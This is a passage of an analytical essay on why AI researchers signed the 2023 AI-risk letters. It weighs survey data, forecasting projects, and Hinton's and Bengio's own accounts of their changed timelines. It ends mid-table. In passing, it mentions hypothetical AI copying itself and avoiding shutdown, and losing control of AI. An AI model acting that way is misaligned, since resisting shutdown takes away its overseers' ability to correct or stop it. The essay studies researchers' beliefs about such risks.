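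Rounding could also have kept the medians steady even if researchers' estimates changed. Suppose a hundred researchers hold estimates spread evenly between 2.5% and 7.5%, and each rounds to the nearest multiple of five. All of them write 5%. If every estimate then rises by one percentage point, twenty researchers write 10% and the rest still write 5%. The median stays at 5%, while the mean rises to 6%. The steady medians are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and the means deserve more attention.

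A change among a small minority would be even harder to detect. If 350 people in a field of 20,000 each raised their estimate by 20 points, the field's mean would rise by only 0.35 points. Many signers of the May statement could therefore have become far more worried without visibly affecting the results.

Some critics doubt that the answers mean much. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The results give his complaint some support. Respondents gave a higher median and mean probability to extinction through loss of control than to AI causing extinction in any way, even though the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more probable. Naming a specific mechanism apparently made the danger easier to imagine.

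It is also somewhat unclear what people mean by 5%. In an earlier experiment on a different group, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave extinction estimates nearly a million times lower than people who had not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a researcher with a minuscule probability in mind would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. That seems right, but the FAQ also reports a median of 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Some of them may have chosen 5% because it sounded sensible for something bad that they couldn't rule out, and they might well have written it again after a real change in their views.

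It is also unclear whether all the respondents were thinking of extinction. AI Impacts guessed in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that much of the "extremely bad" probability referred to disasters on that scale. It was more cautious in the FAQ, noting that some respondents had written about other outcomes and that AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

As with the timeline questions, though, faults in the wording matter less for the change between the two surveys.

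### Why both explanations can claim the result

Supporters of the release explanation can argue that researchers were already concerned, since the 48% figure predates ChatGPT and did not rise afterwards. If researchers did not come to think AI more dangerous, something else must have made them speak out.

They can also point to a second survey from before ChatGPT, conducted in May and June 2022. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the field of getting computers to handle human language. Among the 327 active researchers who responded, 36% of those who took a side agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some respondents objected that the comparison was too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder one.

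But "plausible" is weak enough that a researcher who put the chance at 1% could have agreed. The sample included only about 5% of eligible researchers, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in the field would answer. 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for the field, and the guesses were close to the actual split. This counts somewhat against Hendrycks's claim that people in AI underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried. But someone can think a subject is important without fearing extinction, so researchers may have known that their colleagues took advanced AI seriously and still underestimated how many were frightened of it.

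The updating explanation has an equally natural account of the flat estimates, which is that only the date had to change. Suppose a researcher's conditional risk stays fixed at 5%, and GPT-4 raises her chance of HLMI within 20 years from 30% to 45%. Her estimate of the chance that HLMI arrives in that period and leads to catastrophe goes from

0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% to 0.45 × 0.05 = 2.25%.

Her estimate of the danger over the next two decades has grown by half.

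The questions that AI Impacts repeated could not have detected this, because none had a deadline. A researcher who was sure that HLMI would come eventually would give the same answer whether she expected it in 2040 or 2140. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version limited to the next 100 years, which produced a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The answers might have been much the same in 2022, when the forecast date for HLMI was already well within a century, so a question about the next 20 years would have been more useful.

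Still, an increase of 0.75 percentage points probably didn't lead anyone to sign. Ingrid had long thought advanced AI was dangerous but far off. Her estimate rose much further because she had a far higher conditional risk than the typical respondent and changed her timeline more. People like her may well have signed, but they can't have been typical of the field.

Some researchers do treat long timelines as a reason not to worry. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 42% of the experts agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both. An earlier date could convince that group that a danger they accepted in principle was worth acting on. But people who thought the technology was far away also tended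 to hold other sceptical beliefs, so an earlier date alone might not have worried many of them.

The flat estimates of danger also support the explanation that researchers changed their minds. By October 2023, the view that AI might cause human extinction had gained respectability more conspicuously than any other. If respondents had been following fashion, their estimates of danger should have risen along with their forecasts of progress. They didn't, which makes it more likely that the change in timelines was sincere.

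### Whether less time should mean more danger

Holding conditional risk at 5% simplifies the arithmetic, but an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. If HLMI comes in 2047 instead of 2060, researchers have 13 fewer years to learn how to control it, and governments have 13 fewer to write laws. Anyone who thinks preparation helps should therefore consider HLMI more dangerous if it comes early. By this reasoning, researchers who sincerely came to expect HLMI sooner should also have raised their conditional risk, and there is no sign in the survey that they did.

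Forecasters who have considered the question think that faster AI progress is more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress left less time for policy and society to adapt.

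That fivefold difference overstates the effect of having less time alone, because the scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and some forecasters may have doubted that much more powerful AI would follow this century. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 already matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

The objection is right about the direction of the change, but the change could easily have been too small to notice. Imagine a researcher who is sure that HLMI will come eventually. She thinks it has an 8% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives within 20 years and a 3% chance if it arrives later. When she gives a 30% chance to an early arrival, her overall conditional risk is

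0.30 × 0.08 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 4.5%.

After she raises the chance of an early arrival to 45%, it is 5.25%. She would probably write 5% on the form both times.

Expecting AI sooner would noticeably raise a respondent's estimate of catastrophe only if she thought the risk depended heavily on when AI arrives. If she gives 20% to catastrophe after an early arrival and 2% after a late one, her overall estimate rises from 7.4% to 10.1% as she comes to expect AI sooner. That rise of 2.7 points is about the largest consistent with the two surveys. The flat estimates therefore don't show that respondents were inconsistent, though some may never have connected the two questions.

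Researchers may also have had reasons to lower their estimates of conditional risk. By October 2023, governments were discussing regulation and the public had heard the warnings. A researcher could reasonably have concluded that the world had less time to prepare for advanced AI than she had thought, but would use that time better.

### Sceptics and worriers in the spring of 2023

Some participants in a debate that spring drew that second conclusion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 concerned about it. The project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, almost exactly the period between the March letter and the May statement. Because the same people gave estimates at the start and the end, the project shows changes in individuals' views, which the AI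 Impacts surveys can't.

Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding records on short-term predictions, and the other two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Participants read background material, debated online and argued in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

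Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics did not move in any clear direction. Leaving out one who had made a typing mistake at the start, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. In the concerned group, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. That group therefore became, if anything, slightly less worried over two months of unusually alarming AI news.

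Three of those six gave the response of policymakers and the public as their reason. One lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from 60% to 30%, partly because public awareness had shifted, "currently culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures". Judging by the timing, this was almost certainly the May statement, which warned of extinction.

The group was tiny, and the institute chose its members because they disagreed so strongly. Its first estimates came more than two weeks after GPT-4's release, so some participants may already have changed their minds. The concerned participants had not suddenly discovered the problem. The results show that settled opinions survived a great deal of argument, but the group included nobody like Clara, with a vague worry and no public position.

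The project does, however, show that people can agree about when AI will become highly capable and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet their estimates of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics gave a median answer of 2450 and the concerned group gave 2045.

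After GPT-4, a sceptic could therefore expect capable AI sooner without coming to fear it. Most sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would worry more if AI behaved dangerously, for example by copying itself and avoiding shutdown. GPT-4's exam results did not show such behaviour. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds over the coming years, much as Mei learned from her peers.

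### Estimates of danger since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its FAQ, which refers to work from 2025, still listed the results as forthcoming. The later evidence comes from smaller groups answering different questions.

The closest comparison is between two Forecasting Research Institute projects, a tournament and the 2026 survey. According to Hadshar, the tournament ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The 2026 survey used almost the same threshold, and its medians were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

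Together, the two projects show no sign of a large rise in experts' worry between 2022 and 2026, despite AI's great progress, but they can't rule out a moderate one. The experts in 2026 were no more worried than those in the 2022 tournament. However, they were different people, and the 2022 group included specialists in existential risk, who would be expected to give higher numbers.

Other recent surveys have produced much more alarming figures, mainly because they asked about smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included losses of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, as well as more than a million deaths. According to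 MIT Sloan, the experts included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, so comparing the study with the earlier surveys can't show that fear has grown.

The estimates from the institute's 2026 respondents depended heavily on how severe an event they were asked about. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate for a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by the same year was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

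The Forecasting Research Institute asked some of its experts to rate AI's likely impact by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. Their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The question was about AI's importance, not its danger, and in the second survey 57.5% of experts still expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

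## What signatories said about their own change of mind

None of these surveys shows what any particular signatory believed before 2023, so the nearest thing to direct evidence is what signatories have said about themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have said the most, both described a recent change of mind. They had also talked about AI in public before 2023, so readers can compare their recollections with what they said at the time.

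### When Hinton expected AI

Hinton gave several interviews in early May 2023, just after he left Google. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. He told another interviewer that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away, but now thought 5 to 20 years was more likely.

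The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts a conversation at the Royal Society in London between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades: "No sooner than 2070."

| When he spoke | What he expected | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI no sooner than 2070 | 2070 or later |
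| 1 March 2023 | General-purpose AI in 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence in 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |

The record supports him on the main point. He was describing slightly different things each time, but that can't explain a gap of at least 27 years between the first row and the second.

It also suggests that he changed his mind by more than he remembered. Counting from 2023, an estimate of 30 to 50 years runs from 2053 to 2073, nearly all of it before the earliest date he gave Bostrom. In the March interview, he recalled his old estimate as 20 to 50 years, which fits the 2015 remark even less well. He may have already brought the date forward somewhat between 2015 and 2022, or he may have remembered his old opinion as closer to his new one than it was. He was speaking off the cuff on all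 three occasions, so we can't tell which from the exact numbers.

CBS recorded the March interview on 1 March, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), thirteen days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Hinton said then that he had held his old estimate "until quite recently", so he had begun to change his mind before the public could try GPT-4. He may have heard about it privately, because he talked regularly with Ilya Sutskever, a former student who was then OpenAI's chief scientist. But when people asked Hinton what had changed his mind, he mostly gave other reasons.

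He seems to have revised his timeline once, quickly, and his estimate has barely moved since. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* describes the 2025 figure as a significant acceleration, which is true only in comparison with the March 2023 interview. In calendar years, the 2025 figure is a year later than the range he gave in May 2023, though he did add in 2025 that there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years.

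### What changed Hinton's mind

Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, put the question to Hinton directly. Hinton answered that it had shocked him that Google's large language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He said he had told people for years that AI would not be able to do this for a long time, and had used it as a kind of litmus test. If so, he was in much the same position as Omar, the invented researcher whom GPT-4 had surprised so much.

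The other reason came from his own research. He explained in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* that he had been trying to reduce the enormous amount of energy AI uses. The brain runs on less power than a light bulb, so he designed systems that learned more like a brain. They used less energy, but the more they resembled a brain, the worse they performed.

Hinton thought this was because engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a digital model on different computers and give each copy different material to learn from. The copies can then share what each one learns almost at once. His brain-like systems could pass on what they had learned only slowly, as a teacher does with a student. He had assumed that brains were better than the computer models that imitated them, and told Lazarus he had believed this for 49 of his 50 years in the field. He now concluded that digital intelligence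 might be better.

Few other signatories had access to this evidence. Someone who had spent a month with ChatGPT could still learn something from the failure of Hinton's low-power designs and the conclusion he drew from it. But one researcher's disappointing results are fairly weak evidence for a forecast about digital systems in general. And in the 1980s, when Hinton was sure that brains were superior, computers could already copy stored information perfectly, so part of his change of mind was a late conclusion from a fact he had always known.

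### What Hinton already believed in 2015

The reporter at the Royal Society also asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of how biology has wired them, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He made the same argument to Lazarus in May 2023, including the exception for mothers and babies.

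So one of his main reasons for thinking advanced AI dangerous was at least eight years old. That makes it a little surprising that he told Lazarus he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. The two statements are compatible, since a person can have a good answer ready when asked about a danger and otherwise never think about it, especially if the danger is at least 55 years off. In this respect he is much like Ingrid, who had long thought advanced AI was dangerous and changed only her estimate of when it would arrive. Douglas Hofstadter also kept an old fear and revised his timeline.

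Another part of Hinton's account fits less well with what he said in 2015. He told Lazarus that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked great and certain and the risks distant and uncertain, so working on it had been "a wise decision at the time". This matches what he told Bostrom in 2015 about the risk of losing control. But he also told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, and he believed that agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, he replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So in 2015 he expected serious harm and continued because the work was exciting, but in 2023 he remembered having judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

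### What Hinton held back at Google

News reports tended to simplify Geoffrey Hinton's reasons for leaving Google. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, like CNN, says he left to speak more freely. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* mentions his age and his new view of digital intelligence. Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons: he was 75 and found technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google's conduct and would be more believable from outside, and he thought anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves to some extent.

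The last of these is evidence for the release explanation, and it comes from the person concerned. But that explanation requires him to have held his new view in early 2022. If he reached it in the winter of 2022–23, he can have kept it to himself for only a few months.

Geoffrey Hinton spoke about the dangers of AI while he worked at Google. In 2015 he told a journalist that there was little precedent for controlling something more intelligent than oneself. He still worked there on 1 March 2023, when CBS asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes his answer: "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Two months later he told Lazarus that there was a significant chance of it. He may have become more worried by then, or he may have felt freer to speak, since "That's all I'll say" sounds as if he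 was holding something back.

If asked in confidence in early 2022, Hinton would probably have said that AI smarter than people was decades away, and that people might not be able to control it when it came. What he said in May 2023 was very different, mostly because he had changed his mind. After his views changed, he also removed an obstacle to talking about them.

He did not sign the March letter, but that is no evidence that he was unconcerned at the time. He told Lazarus there was no chance whatsoever of a pause, because China would not join one.

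### Bengio's first account

In his 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers, Bengio described his change of mind in more detail than Hinton did. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument that a powerful system's behaviour might not match what people intended. But he did not take in what this meant for his own career. He still thought AI research was doing good on balance and would keep doing so with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

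Bengio was calm largely because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", so society would enjoy its benefits long before it became dangerous. Safety research also seemed premature, because if human-level systems were going to be very different from the ones in his laboratory, nobody could yet design safeguards for them.

When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. He was particularly interested in what psychologists call *system 2*, or slow, deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some of the ingredients for it, and ChatGPT's incoherent answers seemed to confirm this. Within a month or two, however, its command of language had impressed him, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and just used more computing power and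 more or better data.

He had also spent more than two years on a training method he hoped would supply the missing reasoning ability. If bigger models were already closing part of the gap, and his method might close the rest, he could no longer think human-level AI was centuries away. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that it was 5 to 20 years away.

Bengio's account is some of the best evidence that researchers changed their minds. He connects each step to a system with a known release date, says he resisted at first, and had published the belief he gave up. His research, like Hinton's, also gave him a reason to change his mind that most signatories lacked.

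The essay suggests that he was still changing his mind between his two signatures. When he explains why he signed the March letter, he writes mainly about malicious people, who could cheaply adapt a language model to their own purposes, though he also mentions losing control of highly autonomous systems. He then describes reading more about AI safety and concluding that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If he told the story in order, he accepted the argument most relevant to extinction after signing the first document, and possibly before signing the second.

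### How Bengio retold it

Bengio has told the story many times since, and the main events stay the same. The differences are mostly in what he emphasises.

TIME, which interviewed him in late August 2023, describes his first reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral". That is hard to reconcile with his sitting down to look for mistakes. But TIME also says he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, which agrees with the essay. The journalist may have compressed several months into one moment.

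A few months later, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio added that he had known about the argument for about a decade. David Krueger, one of his master's students, was already very concerned about the danger. Bengio had not paid much attention, partly because AI seemed so far off and partly because he "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". He agreed when the interviewer gave his old estimate as 20 to 100 years, although "decades to centuries" suggests something longer.

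He also said that five or ten years earlier, he might have replied that people would just build AI to do what they wanted. Russell's book had begun to persuade him that this was harder than it sounded. So his estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if it were built, probably began to rise in 2019, and in 2023 he came to expect it sooner. He said the conclusion followed directly once his timeline had shortened.

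The podcast host Robert Wiblin asked Bengio about his change of mind again on 16 April 2026. Bengio put far more weight on his feelings than he had in the essay, where he wrote that he "believed the arguments" for ignoring the danger. He now said that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future, because he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He said that love for his children overcame this.

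This is consistent with the essay, in which he also wrote about the need for a positive self-image and about his young grandchild, but the emphasis has changed. The essay explains in detail what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do and why it surprised him. In the interview with Wiblin, he describes ChatGPT mainly as the moment when he could no longer hide from the problem. Someone who knew only the interview would think he was like Rafael, who avoided an argument because it threatened his work. In the essay, he also resembles Omar a good deal.

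Wiblin was wary of this kind of explanation. He finds it unpersuasive when critics say that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction or want to believe their safety work matters. If wanting to feel good about his work explains why Bengio used to be calm, some other wish could explain why he is now alarmed. Bengio agreed that people have to answer each other's arguments one at a time, and in the essay he had accepted that biases were probably still affecting his thinking. His motives are also the hardest part of the story to check, because nobody can go back and find out why he did not think harder about Russell's book, whereas anyone can still read his old papers on reasoning.

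The same conversation shows that memory can be unreliable even about public remarks. Wiblin recalled that Bengio had told the New York Times in 2019 that worries about losing control were "completely delusional and fantastical". Bengio said he had not used those words. Wiblin then corrected himself, saying the word was "ridiculous" and may have referred only to the scenario in the *Terminator* films. Bengio thought that was right and pointed out that the films involve time travel.

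If so, Bengio publicly dismissed at least the popular version of the danger in the same year that he read Russell. A supporter of the release explanation could reply that a researcher who was hiding a worry might have said the same thing. But Bengio has since admitted to being short-sighted and avoiding an uncomfortable subject, which is less flattering than saying he had been worried for years and afraid to speak. He has described a taboo on the subject among AI researchers, but he doesn't say in any of these accounts that it kept him quiet.

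Bengio also told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. That would make it less likely that one simply copied the other, and their reasons do differ, since Hinton stressed PaLM and his low-power experiments while Bengio stressed ChatGPT and deliberate reasoning. But their conclusions were not entirely independent, because both men were reacting to the same kind of language model in the same few months. Bengio could also have learned that Hinton was uneasy without speaking to him, since CBS published its interview with Hinton on 25 March, while Bengio was still adjusting his views.

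### The early signatories of the March letter

Few signatories are famous enough for journalists to ask them how their views developed. The best source on the others is a study of early signatories of the March letter by Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who conducted it for a course in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%), 21 through in-person conversations and the rest through a form.

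The signatories interviewed had little in common except a wish for AI development to slow down. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with "almost every line" of the letter and said that doomsday was not imminent. He signed because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market. Most of the interviewees talked more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies than about the letter's apocalyptic scenario.

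The study does not show whether signatories had changed their minds. Its two forms, one with 20 questions and the other with 11, covered why people had signed, whether they thought artificial general intelligence was likely within a lifetime, and what made them nervous about AI. The interviews covered the letter, the current state of AI and the signatories' hopes for it. Neither form included a question about whether or when people's views had changed, so a signatory who had been worried since 2010 could have given the same answers as one who had become worried in February.

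Some of them volunteered a comparison with the past anyway. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, is the clearest example of a change of mind. Until about four months before he spoke to Struckman on 24 April, he had represented one of the world's biggest software automation projects. He told her he had never before felt that technology posed a serious risk to jobs, and that this time the risk felt "so tangible and so real". He had plainly changed his mind about employment, but that doesn't show he had come to believe AI might kill everyone.

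Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, had supported open-source software all his life. On 8 May he told Struckman that he found it "deeply uncomfortable" to think about whether companies should release the new models as open source. His discomfort sounds recent because it conflicts with that long-held principle, but he did not say when it began. He was most worried about countries using AI in war.

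Andrew Barto, who signed both documents, spoke to Struckman on 27 April. He said that in the early days of reinforcement learning it was exciting when a system did something its designers did not expect, but that it "doesn't seem so cool when it's available to the world". Barto had known for years that such systems could go wrong. He told Struckman that the last section of his textbook discusses a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that a machine may give people exactly what they ask for when they should have asked for something else. The difference for Barto was that the systems had left the laboratory. He compared the companies to a civil engineer who builds a new kind of bridge and lets the public try it.

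His case fits neither explanation neatly, because he was responding to the new fact that companies had given these systems to the public before anyone understood them well. He did not need to revise his view of how learning systems behave, and he had not been hiding it.

One signatory, Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, did describe a long-standing worry about hype. He wrote on 24 April that he had "been concerned for years" that poorly reviewed publications and the popular press were promoting AI research badly, so that people misunderstood what AI could do and gave too little thought to potential harm. This does not strongly support the release explanation, because someone who thought talk of extinction was part of the problem could naturally have the same worry.

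Several signatories said the letter had seemed a useful opportunity. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he signed because the main signatories gave it a chance of influencing the public. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, stressed the importance of going public. These accounts support the idea that speaking out had become more worthwhile by 2023, but they don't show how long the signatories had held their views.

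Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the limits of their sample. Almost three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and those who did may have been the ones with the most to say. The interviewees all spoke after the letter had become famous, and they read and approved what the paper said about them. That review protected them from misquotation but also let them tidy up their reasons.

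### What people remember of their old opinions

Psychologists and political scientists have studied how well people remember what they used to think, and the results are not encouraging.

The best-known finding comes from *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an unfamiliar historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible outcomes. He told some of them which outcome had occurred. Those people judged that outcome more predictable than the other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They were largely unaware that the information had influenced them.

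Bengio called the new systems' command of language "completely unexpected", and Hinton said that PaLM had shocked him. These admissions of surprise are more credible because hindsight would have tempted both men to claim more foresight than they had, since a researcher looking back from May 2023 would tend to feel that GPT-4 had been fairly predictable.

Gregory Markus, a political scientist, found a similar problem with people's memories of their own opinions. In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), he used a study in which the same Americans gave their opinions on political issues in 1973 and 1982, and in 1982 also recalled what they had thought in 1973. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their current opinions than to the ones they had given nine years earlier, and people who had changed their minds often did not know it.

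This finding favours the view that researchers changed their minds in 2023. Some of those who said they had always worried about AI will have been projecting a new worry into the past. People who reported a change did so despite the usual tendency to remember old views as closer to current ones, so they may have changed even more than they said. Hinton's dates fit this pattern, since he remembered his old timeline as shorter than the one he gave Bostrom.

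People can also exaggerate how much they have changed, not only how consistent they have been. Michael Ross, a psychologist, argued in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989) that people work out their old opinions more than they remember them. They start from what they think now, then ask whether they have any reason to think they have changed. If they see none, they assume they always thought the same, but if they see one, they may invent a change or exaggerate a real one.

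He and Michael Conway had shown this with a course in study skills. Students who took the course later remembered their original skills as worse than they had reported before it began, although the course did not improve their grades. They expected to have improved, so they revised their memory of where they had started downward.

In the spring of 2023, researchers had good reason to expect that their views had changed. Newspapers were describing ChatGPT as a revolution, and Lazarus called Hinton's new position an "Oppenheimer-style U-turn", after the physicist who came to fear the atomic bomb he had helped to build. People who see themselves as converts tend to remember having been calmer than they were. That may be why Hinton recalled ignoring a threat that he had a ready argument about in 2015. If so, he understated both how far his timeline had moved and how much he used to worry.

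The two tendencies can make opposite histories sound alike. Suppose Clara's credence in an AI catastrophe rose from 0.01 in 2022 to 0.10 in 2023, but her memory of the old figure has drifted halfway towards the new one. She will recall about 0.055. Now suppose instead that her credence was 0.10 all along, but in the excitement of 2023 she became convinced that she must have changed her mind, so she halves her old figure and recalls 0.05. In both cases, she would tell an interviewer that her credence had roughly doubled.

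People's accounts of their past are most useful when they can be compared with something they said or wrote at the time. Hinton's 2015 conversation and Bengio's papers on reasoning allow that comparison. Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees mostly described how they felt without giving a dated record, though Barto's textbook is the main exception.

### Reasons to claim a conversion

Memory aside, a signatory might have had reason to say they had changed their mind recently. A researcher who became worried in February 2023 has much less to answer for than one who had privately feared for years that AI might kill everyone and had kept building it. Hinton's claim that his decision had been wise at the time depends on his having changed his mind recently.

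Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that people take notice when someone changes sides because this is rare. So a scientist who wants governments to act has some reason to present himself as a former optimist.

But admitting a change of mind also means admitting a mistake, and these two men had a large one to admit. Hinton had to say that he had been wrong about the relative merits of brains and computers for almost his entire career. Aaron Brindle, who had handled his publicity at Google, gently warned him that this might overshadow everything else he had achieved. Bengio wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted", and that it is painful for researchers to think they may have contributed to something so destructive. People sometimes make embarrassing admissions for strategic reasons, but both men had easier ways to warn the public.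 They could have said that they had always had some concerns and that events had made those concerns urgent, and Hinton could have cited a 2015 magazine article as evidence of his.

The larger distortion is probably in which signatories the public heard from. By the autumn of 2023, Hinton had received more than a thousand interview requests. Newspapers were not interested in a signatory who had been mildly worried since 2016 and signed because a friend sent the email. Dramatic changes of mind will therefore be much more common in published accounts than among the signatories as a whole. Hinton and Bengio are good evidence that some leading researchers changed their minds, but we can't reliably estimate from their cases how many others did.

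Dan Hendrycks spoke of industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, but neither Hinton, Bengio nor any of the early signatories quoted by Struckman and Kupiec describes having hidden a fear of extinction for years. Such an account would be the strongest support for the release explanation. People who hid this fear may exist and have good reason to keep quiet, since they would have to explain why they said nothing while they helped to build the technology.

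## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

Further interviews may never uncover a researcher who hid a fear of extinction, because someone who lied to one interviewer will probably lie to the next. Political scientists have a similar problem in countries where criticising the government is dangerous. They have found several ways around this, and some would work on AI researchers.

### A purge in the middle of a survey

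On the evening of 25 September 2006, Chinese state television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed its leader in Shanghai, Chen Liangyu, and was investigating him for corruption. Chen was popular in the city. Most foreign news media treated his fall as part of a power struggle between President Hu Jintao and the supporters of Hu's predecessor.

Interviewers for a national survey happened to be working in Shanghai at the time. They had already questioned 119 residents, and they questioned another 281 over the following weeks. In *Lying or Believing?*, Jiang and Yang used this timing to compare what people were willing to say about the government with what they really thought.

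The study measured expressed support with three questions that had an obviously safe answer, such as whether following the government can never be wrong. It measured actual support with three questions only indirectly related to the purge: how happy people were, whether the courts always side with the government in major cases, and which group had gained most in the past ten years. Someone who believed the official story should have been pleased that the Party had caught a crook, and more likely to say that officials had gained most. Someone who thought Chen was the victim of a power struggle should have become less happy and more cynical about the courts, but should not have concluded that corruption was worse than before.

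Compared with the trend in eleven other provinces, expressed support in Shanghai rose by up to 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from person to person), while actual support fell by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations.

This result depends on whether the indirect questions were less sensitive. In 2013 Jiang and Yang tested this online. They asked some people for their own answers and others for the answers most people would give. The two groups differed on the direct questions but not on the indirect ones. The interviewers' ages provided another check. After the purge, Shanghai residents expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they could more easily have mistaken for officials, than to young ones. There was no clear sign of this difference before the purge.

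But inconsistent answers don't prove that anyone lied. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, point out that a thoughtful person may approve of the government on one issue and disapprove on another, and that a bored person may answer at random. They reanalysed the Shanghai survey with a method that groups people by their pattern of answers.

| Group | Before the purge | After the purge |
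|---|---|---|
| Consistently supportive | 63% | 65% |
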